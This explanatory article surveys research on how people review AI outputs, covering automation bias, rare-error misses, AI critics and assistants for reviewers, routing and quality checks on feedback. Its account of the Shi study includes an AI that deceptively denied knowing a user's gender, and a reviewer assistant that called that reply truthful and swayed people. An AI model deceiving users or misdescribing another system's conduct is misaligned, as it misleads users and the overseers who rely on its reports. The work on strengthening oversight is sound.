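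The study had 120 participants and 1,800 image reviews. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. The model's own boxes scored 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.28% without the colours and 88.98% with them, so the improvement was about 50% larger with the colours. Average time per image also fell, from 26.69 to 24.76 seconds, though this result is less certain than the gain in quality.

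The colours led participants to edit uncertain boxes more often. Without them, participants tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave the uncertain ones alone. The benefits appeared mostly on harder images, with no significant benefit on easy ones. Adjusting for the quality of the model's original boxes shrank the overall gain to a level that could be chance, but the gain on medium and difficult images remained.

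As with choosing outputs by confidence, reviewers can miss errors that the model makes confidently. Participants who saw the colours edited the blue boxes less often, and in the refund example a missing highlight could discourage the agent from checking an amount based on the wrong policy. Random checks of unhighlighted passages would help too.

Explanations are a less reliable aid. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom work through each explanation and instead treat its presence as a general sign that the AI is competent. An explanation can then make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* disputes that this effect is unavoidable and argues that people choose whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance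 only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

A useful test for what to put beside a draft is whether it makes the draft easier to check. A paragraph on why a $400 refund is fair gives the agent more to read without making the amount easier to check. A link to the exact policy clause, next to the booking dates and the calculation, might let the agent find a mistake in seconds. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still, so holding back part of the answer to make people think is not necessarily better. A separate AI assistant could also help reviewers, but they would then have to decide when to trust it too.

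### Passed checks and time to look

Many outputs go through automatic checks before reviewers see them, and a pass can look like stronger evidence than it is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the checks caught in another two, and contained a silent error that the checks missed in the last two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

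Participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which there was a result. The rate rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the error. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had failed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made some check beyond the required one, but many of these checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, could not have exposed the error. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence of the error, but in five of those they failed to recognise it.

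In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, since the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. An organisation that counts tests or clicks would record both tests as careful review.

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that systems make clear what a passed check covers and which requirements remain untested. They didn't test this proposal, and their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a pass, because the visible and silent errors differed in other ways. Feedback seemed to help, though. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice and differences between tasks may explain some of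 the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall they did no better on silent errors after a visible failure than before one.

This checking takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have helped on the other tasks. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people said they checked less under time pressure. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Beck and colleagues also found that slower participants missed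 fewer errors, after adjusting for other differences, but rejected more correct suggestions.

Reviewers can work faster without becoming less accurate, though. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' participants were both quicker and more accurate when the colours directed their attention. None of these three studies assigned people to work at different speeds, so they don't establish a safe number of reviews per hour. They do suggest that a uniform target is a poor idea, because a reviewer may need one minute for a simple reply and ten for a complicated calculation. When time is short, reviewing fewer outputs properly gives better feedback than approving all of them at a glance.

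### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target was present in visual searches. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

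People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So even if 10% of drafts contain some fault, reviewers may miss a type of fault that occurs once in a thousand drafts.

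Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to solve this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people usually report fewer of the real targets and fewer false ones. They demand more evidence before reporting something and stop searching sooner.

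This effect can be large even when the reviewer loses no skill. If the reviewer in the earlier table becomes more reluctant to object and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the same d′ gives a catch rate of only 44%, down from 70%. With 20 faulty drafts in 1,000, the reviewer would catch about 9 instead of 14. But the rejections would be more reliable, with 9 of 19 correct instead of 14 of 63. A team may prefer this more reluctant reviewer if it wants clean training examples, but not if it wants to protect customers.

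Because this change can happen within a session, a fall in the catch rate after a model improves is not evidence of deskilling. The change also makes the experiments on automation bias harder to apply at work. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set and in more than half of the cases that Beck and colleagues scored, and two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* began with faulty code. Reviewers of a good model see far fewer errors, so their catch rates could well be lower than in these experiments.

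Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of faulty outputs, a majority of three will miss about 65% and a majority of seven 71%.

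The paper also reports a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images each person saw had known answers and came with feedback. In some groups 20% of these images showed cancerous cells, and in others 50%. The 50% mix led people to miss fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images too, but to raise more false alarms.

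Asking for a likelihood instead of a yes or no also helped. With known-answer items at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells, while averaging nine likelihoods missed far fewer. When the researchers also used the known-answer items to correct people's tendency to guess too low, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Giving a likelihood takes more thought than answering yes or no, but it also records how unsure the person is.

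An organisation can also concentrate the practice into short bursts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which people did a brief block of searches with frequent targets and feedback between long blocks with rare targets and no feedback. They became readier to report a target, and this carried over into the long blocks. However, the extra searches take time away from real cases, and people who are readier to report a target usually raise more false alarms.

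The choice of practice items also matters. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed practice searches, which had known targets and feedback, into ordinary ones, and people missed fewer rare targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the practice searches. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards features of the target they had practised on, but they didn't inspect more of the image or become readier to report a target. If the same holds for text, support agents who practise only on wrong refund amounts may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing a missing cancellation deadline.

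## Giving reviewers an AI assistant

A second AI can also help reviewers by suggesting a verdict, criticising the output or splitting the task into smaller questions. In the $400 refund example, an assistant could warn the agent that the draft relies on the wrong policy. The agent may then catch a fault they would have missed, but may also stop looking for faults that the assistant doesn't mention.

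Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this with 416 people recruited online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items involved judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan, judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, or answering a factual question. For each item, three people answered alone, three answered with one kind of assistant, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's verdict. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also answered the items on their own.

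### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items that people got right and the model got wrong. Choosing the people's answer on those items would correct an error. The risk is the share that people got wrong and the model got right, where choosing the people's answer would introduce an error. For Sonnet and unaided people, the results per 1,000 items were:

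| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

The opportunity is 12.7% and the risk is 15.5%, which gives the accuracy of people alone:

people's accuracy = model's accuracy − risk + opportunity = 65.3% − 15.5% + 12.7% = 62.5%

Someone who always knew which answer to choose would be right whenever either was right:

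accuracy of a perfect choice = model's accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The gain over the better of the two judges always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, the gain is therefore zero, however accurate they are.

A less accurate judge can still give a useful second opinion. Unaided people were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test items, always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have given 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for choosing between Sonnet's answers and people's. An assistant built on a second model is likely to get some of the same things wrong as the first.

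### How assistance changed people's verdicts

One assistant used Sonnet to suggest up to three answers, each with a short reason. People saw the answers in random order and weren't told which one Sonnet ranked first. The other assistant used Gemini to break each item into subtasks and answer each subtask several times. If the answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it filled one in for the person to check or edit. Otherwise, it left the subtask blank. Gemini then split any unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

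| Help | Model compared | Accuracy, all items | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Suggested answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With suggested answers, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, so even someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the assisted person's answer would be right only about 72% of the time.

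The effect varied widely between tasks. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness, but suggested answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that call for a web search. The robot plans are the closest to a test of how often reviewers catch problems. People working alone correctly refused 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while people who saw suggested answers refused 81.2% and people who worked through subtasks refused 84.9%. People with help also refused fewer safe plans, so part of the difference may come from a greater readiness to approve plans.

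Neither assistant got people to think for themselves as much as its designers intended. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's first-ranked answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly checked its work.

In one conversation from the deception dataset, a user asked about their "demographic trend" for eating disorders, and the AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information. All three unaided people recognised this reply as deceptive. The reviewers' assistant suggested both verdicts, but it described the reply as truthful to support the verdict that it was not deceptive, and two of the three people who saw the suggestions chose that verdict.

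Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability. But a weaker group would probably have done worse on every kind of item, and the assisted groups did better where the model was right. They classed the model as right or wrong by the answer it gave on its own, which wasn't necessarily the advice people saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when answering alone, but the assistants couldn't. Because each form of help used a different model, the results can't show which form is better.

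*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that found a milder version of the same pattern. People saw a model's two most likely answers on questions where it had low confidence, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The help did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors, but the 5.3-point rise could be due to chance.

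Xu and colleagues also tried subtasks, which helped with reading long texts but not with spotting deception. The model split conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and never checked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall objective first.

### Routing between people and the model

An organisation can also have people and the model work separately and use software, called a router, to choose whose answer to use for each item. The router improves on the model only if the human answers it chooses correct more errors than they introduce. On the 1,000 items above, sending 200 at random to people would correct about 25 errors and introduce about 31.

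Most routers rely on confidence. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose the more confident of people and the model, used the people's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, or used both confidence scores to predict which was right. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points less accurate than people or the model alone, whichever was better. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people did raise accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, a small part of the possible 12-point gain. With people who had seen suggested answers, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

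Confidence was too weak a guide to errors. When comparing an item the model got right with one it got wrong, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the three people was a weaker guide, at 64%. With Gemini, one routing rule chose the people's answer on only 54 of 3,163 questions, and another never chose it.

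On the three datasets about unsafe plans and deception, where corrections mattered most, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by both a router based on how consistently each side answered and two routers that read the question. On the other five datasets, the figure was 3 to 4%. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer to an unsafe plan every time, which the consistency-based router treated as certainty.

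Routing the model's least certain cases to people can work on a single, well-understood task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and a model check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well on this task, and people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the hard sentences, but either of these may not hold on other tasks.

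### When people edit the work of a better model

In most review systems the reviewer makes the final decision, so no router protects a good output from a bad edit. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields. Most had access to one of 13 language models, and a control group had none. Experts graded the work out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled a participant's pay.

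On tasks that needed no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it averaged 4.34. Merali also had the experts grade what the models wrote by themselves. Those grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, and the best models averaged more than 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had.

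Participants therefore improved on the weakest models, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, but submitted worse work than the strongest models produced alone. Merali suggests that people aim for a certain standard and stop there. The experiment didn't test this, and participants were producing their own work rather than reviewing a finished draft. It could also have missed a modest upward trend, because the participants were spread over 13 models. Still, if an organisation trained a strong model on such edits as corrections, the model would learn to write worse.

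Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so a team that tracks only speed would see the assistant getting steadily better.

### Critics that point out errors

A critic is a model that lists possible problems in an output and lets the reviewer decide whether they are real. OpenAI built CriticGPT, an influential early critic, to help the people who rated ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes its training. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained the critic to write critiques that people would rank highly. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug in each program, they could tell when a critique had missed it.

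OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into the code than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. People reviewing code with its help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. They wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. However, they reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

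McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques said the same of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers see problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported one. Still, it shows that a critic can direct reviewers to bad training data. The team didn't test whether the better ratings led to a better model.

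Critics have since spread to other kinds of work, including peer review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many mistaken criticisms a reviewer would have to read to find those 93 errors.

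*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that models are weak at catching omissions. When checking flawed chains of reasoning, they flagged contradictions in every attempt and caught invented facts in 95.6% of attempts, but caught missing steps in only 28.4%. Missing steps were also the hardest errors for people to catch. An agent who doesn't notice that a reply omits the cancellation deadline may therefore get little help from a critic, and a fixed checklist of what a reply must contain could be more useful.

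### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of what an assistant should show. Separate groups checked the sentences where the model had low confidence, and each group saw different parts of the model's fact-check. People who saw the evidence, the model's reasoning and its verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 79.3% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Using this group's majority vote for the 280 uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

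A quotation from a policy helps even if the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the reviewer can read it and draw a different one. The results in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) are consistent with this. Across seven models, larger size and further training made answers more accurate but didn't make the models' justifications more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but adding relevant outside information did.

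Several other studies from 2026 found that assistance helped people catch errors:

- *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant with citations on people checking court claims that defendants hadn't answered. Average accuracy rose by 6.0% and review time fell by more than 25%. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong positive findings, with no sign that people missed more.
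- *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, people using an "evaluative" assistant, a design meant to help them weigh the options instead of recommending one, were right 28 points more often than people who saw a conventional AI explanation. The comparison is between two kinds of help, so it doesn't show how people would have done alone.
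- *ExCritique* (2026) found that people identified more faulty AI explanations with a tool that displayed them visually than with a simpler tool.

Debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers, has given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The 41.3% measures judges' prior beliefs, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been if they had checked for themselves. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, and a one-round debate made them no more accurate than working alone.

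### When an assistant is worth having

An assistant is worth having if reviewers catch more faults with it at an acceptable false-alarm rate, or catch as many in less time. That is most likely when it supplies evidence they can check quickly and tends to find faults they miss. But a higher catch rate can hide a growing dependence on the assistant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and an assistant flags 80 of the faulty drafts along with 90 sound ones:

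| | Faulty drafts the assistant flags (80) | Faulty drafts it misses (20) | All faulty drafts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the reviewer alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Caught by the reviewer with the assistant | 72 | 4 | 76 |

Customers are better off because the reviewer and assistant together stop six more faulty drafts than the reviewer did alone. But the reviewer now catches only 20% of the faults that the assistant misses, down from 50%. Rejecting every draft the assistant flags would stop 80 faulty drafts, more than the two stop together, so the reviewer mainly helps by approving the 90 sound drafts that the assistant flags. If an update makes the assistant miss more faults, the reviewer will catch few of them.

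A team should therefore track the catch rate on faults the assistant missed, alongside the overall catch rate and the false-alarm rate. To measure these rates, the team can independently establish the correct verdicts for a random sample of drafts, then give each draft to one reviewer with the assistant and another without it. Detecting a fall in the first rate from 50% to 20% would take about 40 faults the assistant missed, or about 2,000 drafts in this example. Planting faults takes less work, though McAleese and colleagues warn that inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally. Both conditions also need the same number of reviewers per draft. In Shi and colleagues' early data, one dataset had about seven unaided answers per question and three assisted ones, which made working alone look better simply because more people voted.

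Reviewers may also be poor at noticing when the assistant is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the reviewer in the first table. They seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong, which limited both the harm from its errors and the benefit from its correct ratings.

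The benefit can also disappear as reviewers improve. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after the reviewers had practised, and found that their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

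## Checking reviewers' feedback before the model learns from it

A reviewer who misreads the refund policy may change a correct $200 to $400, and a model trained on that correction will learn to overpay. Organisations therefore check at least some feedback before using it. They can mix a few cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work, which costs little. Paying an expert to decide a case afresh, or waiting to see how it turned out, costs more. Each of these checks misses some kinds of mistake.

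### Known-answer items

A known-answer item is a case for which the team already knows the correct verdict. The team mixes these items into reviewers' other work without telling them which cases are tests. It can reuse cases that experts have settled or insert an error into a correct draft. The test items need to include correct drafts as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

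Suppose an agent catches 40 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A colleague who catches 45 of 50 has an interval of 79% to 96%, so the team can't be confident that the colleague is better. The team would need around 250 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side. An agent who reads 200 drafts a day, 2% of them with a planted error, would see 50 planted errors in two and a half working weeks and 250 in about three months.

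These items reveal carelessness and misunderstandings of the rules they cover. They can't show whether a reviewer's verdict on a given ordinary case is right, and they don't test for faults that nobody thought to plant.

### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have used known-answer items for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

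*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that the scores can be too unreliable to judge individuals. It compared each screener's hit rate on even and odd days. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, probably because the fake threats were so easy to spot that nearly everyone scored highly. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The checked-baggage system also showed each threat in a fixed place in a fixed bag, so luck affected the scores less.

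The largest study covers 1,199,838 fake threats, 728 screeners and four years at one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not chance. They found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability grows with the number of test items:

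new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is how many times longer the test becomes. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. Doubling the number of fakes to 200 gives a reliability of 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Over the whole study, a reliability of 0.9 required an average of 481 fakes per screener in half a year, while the average screener saw 345.

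The test also became less informative over time. Reaching 0.7 took 93 fakes in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because hit rates had risen and screeners' scores had bunched near the top. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these two explanations and advise replacing the easiest images once the average approaches 90%.

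Researchers checked whether screeners' hit rates on fake items predict how well they catch real ones, using 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79%. Those whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85%. Hit rates were higher on fakes than on real items, though, so a screener who finds 90% of fakes probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

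One reason is that some fake threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside bags. Screeners might learn to look for projection flaws instead of weapons. Planted errors in text carry the same risk, since an error as obvious as a $4,000 refund on a $200 booking is a poor test of whether reviewers can catch real ones.

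Planting items also changes the behaviour it measures, because Becker and colleagues found that people mainly get better at finding the kinds of target they practise on. A score on planted refund errors may therefore overstate how well agents catch other mistakes. Buser and colleagues warn that the feedback can also mislead, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted fake may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

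Hit rates need to be read alongside false-alarm rates. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of cabin baggage, the rate at which screeners raised alarms when no fake was present ranged from 0 to 19%. Some of those alarms were for real prohibited items, so the software couldn't calculate a true false-alarm rate. The checked-baggage system could, because half of its test images showed harmless bags.

### A second blind reviewer

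A second reviewer can check ordinary cases, for which no known answer exists. This person judges the same item without seeing the first verdict. The method doubles the cost of every item it covers, but it finds slips and individual misunderstandings. Suppose two reviewers each judge 1,000 items and mark 50 as harmful:

| | B: harmful | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
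| A: acceptable | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A senior reviewer spending a minute on each of the 40 disagreements could settle them in under an hour, but this would leave every error that A and B share. To estimate how many harmful items both missed, suppose that neither raised any false alarms and that they missed items independently. B found 30 of A's 50 harmful items, which suggests that B catches 60% of them. Since B found 50 in total, there would be about 83 harmful items. A and B found 70 between them, which leaves about 13 that neither found.

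The true number is probably higher, because some items are hard for everyone. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have had conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. If both reviewers saw the model's draft first, they may also both repeat its mistake. The senior reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the items the two reviewers agreed on. Based on the figures above, a sample of 200 from the 930 items both accepted would contain about three harmful ones.

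### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A and B agree on 960 of 1,000 items, or 96%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 5% of items at random would agree on most of them too. Both would mark 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items and both would accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which gives 90.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

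kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means that reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would predict. Low kappa suggests that the instructions are unclear, the task is hard or a reviewer is careless. The verdicts can be wrong even when kappa is high, because reviewers may misread the policy in the same way.

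Kappa also depends on how common faults are. Two reviewers might each catch 70% of faulty drafts, wrongly reject 5% of sound ones and make independent errors. With 100 faulty drafts in 1,000, their kappa is about 0.37. If the model improves and only 20 are faulty, kappa falls to 0.14, although the reviewers' error rates haven't changed and their raw agreement has risen from 87% to 90%. A team that tracks kappa over time could easily conclude that its reviewers have got worse when in fact the model has improved.

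A few typing slips can lower measured agreement as much as real differences of judgement do. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used a rule-based program to decide when a supervisor should step in and correct an AI agent, and compared its decisions with people's. One annotator judged 60 episodes without knowing which version of the agent had produced them, and agreement with the program (kappa) was 0.791. The annotator had mistakenly pressed "n" instead of "y" three times, and correcting those slips raised kappa to 0.921.

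Zavattari and colleagues follow good practice by reporting both figures and keeping a record of the changes. If a team looks for slips only where two verdicts differ, its corrections can only raise agreement, because slips that produce a match stay in the data. Undo buttons and a confirmation step for unusual verdicts would prevent some of these slips.

A check can easily stop being blind. In the same study, the first author judged another set of episodes whose file names contained the correct answer. The author reported not noticing this, and agreement was high (kappa = 0.933), but the paper gives this result less weight than the independent annotator's.

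### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Agreement alone doesn't reveal which reviewer is wrong. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. For verdicts of "faulty" or "sound", it works like this:

1. Collect verdicts from three or more reviewers on each item, and take the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth.
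2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the share of items that are faulty and each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each item is faulty.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a 66% probability counts as 0.66 of a faulty item and 0.34 of a sound one. Repeat until the numbers settle.

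Two reviewers aren't enough, because many different combinations of error rates would produce the same table of verdicts.

Step 3 compares two explanations of the verdicts. Suppose that 10% of items are faulty. Reviewer A catches 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1%, while B and C each catch 60% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On one item, A marks a fault and the others don't:

if faulty: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144

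if sound: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0073

The probability that the item is faulty is 0.0144 ÷ (0.0144 + 0.0073), or 66%. On another item, B and C mark a fault and A doesn't. The same calculation gives 0.0036 ÷ (0.0036 + 0.0089), or 29%. A majority vote would pass the first item and mark the second as faulty.

The method still works well with some bad reviewers. A reviewer who clicks at random flags sound items as often as faulty ones, so their verdicts cancel out of the calculation. If a reviewer is reliably wrong, the calculation reverses their verdicts, which makes them useful.

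The method fails when reviewers share a mistake, because it assumes that their errors are independent given the item's true status. If B and C both learned the refund policy from the same outdated page, the method counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. It may even rate A, who knows the current policy, as the unreliable one. Adding known-answer items helps, because the team can set their true status in advance instead of letting the majority determine it.

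### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, an expert independently reviews a case and decides the verdict that will serve as its reference answer. Known-answer items usually come from adjudication, which can also correct a mistake that every ordinary reviewer makes. The expert should decide before seeing the earlier verdicts, for the same reason that it is better for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the model's verdict.

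*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough process for reviewing the tasks in OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each task went through at least three human reviews, with an average of five. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then checked that it was typical of the work and that a colleague could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer, also an expert, sent the writer comments until the task was good enough.

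OpenAI's researchers chose the reviewers by reading all the early tasks themselves and promoting the experts who wrote the best ones. The researchers kept checking samples of what the reviewers approved. AI models also flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a task that was too simple, but the experts treated those flags as suggestions and made the final decision.

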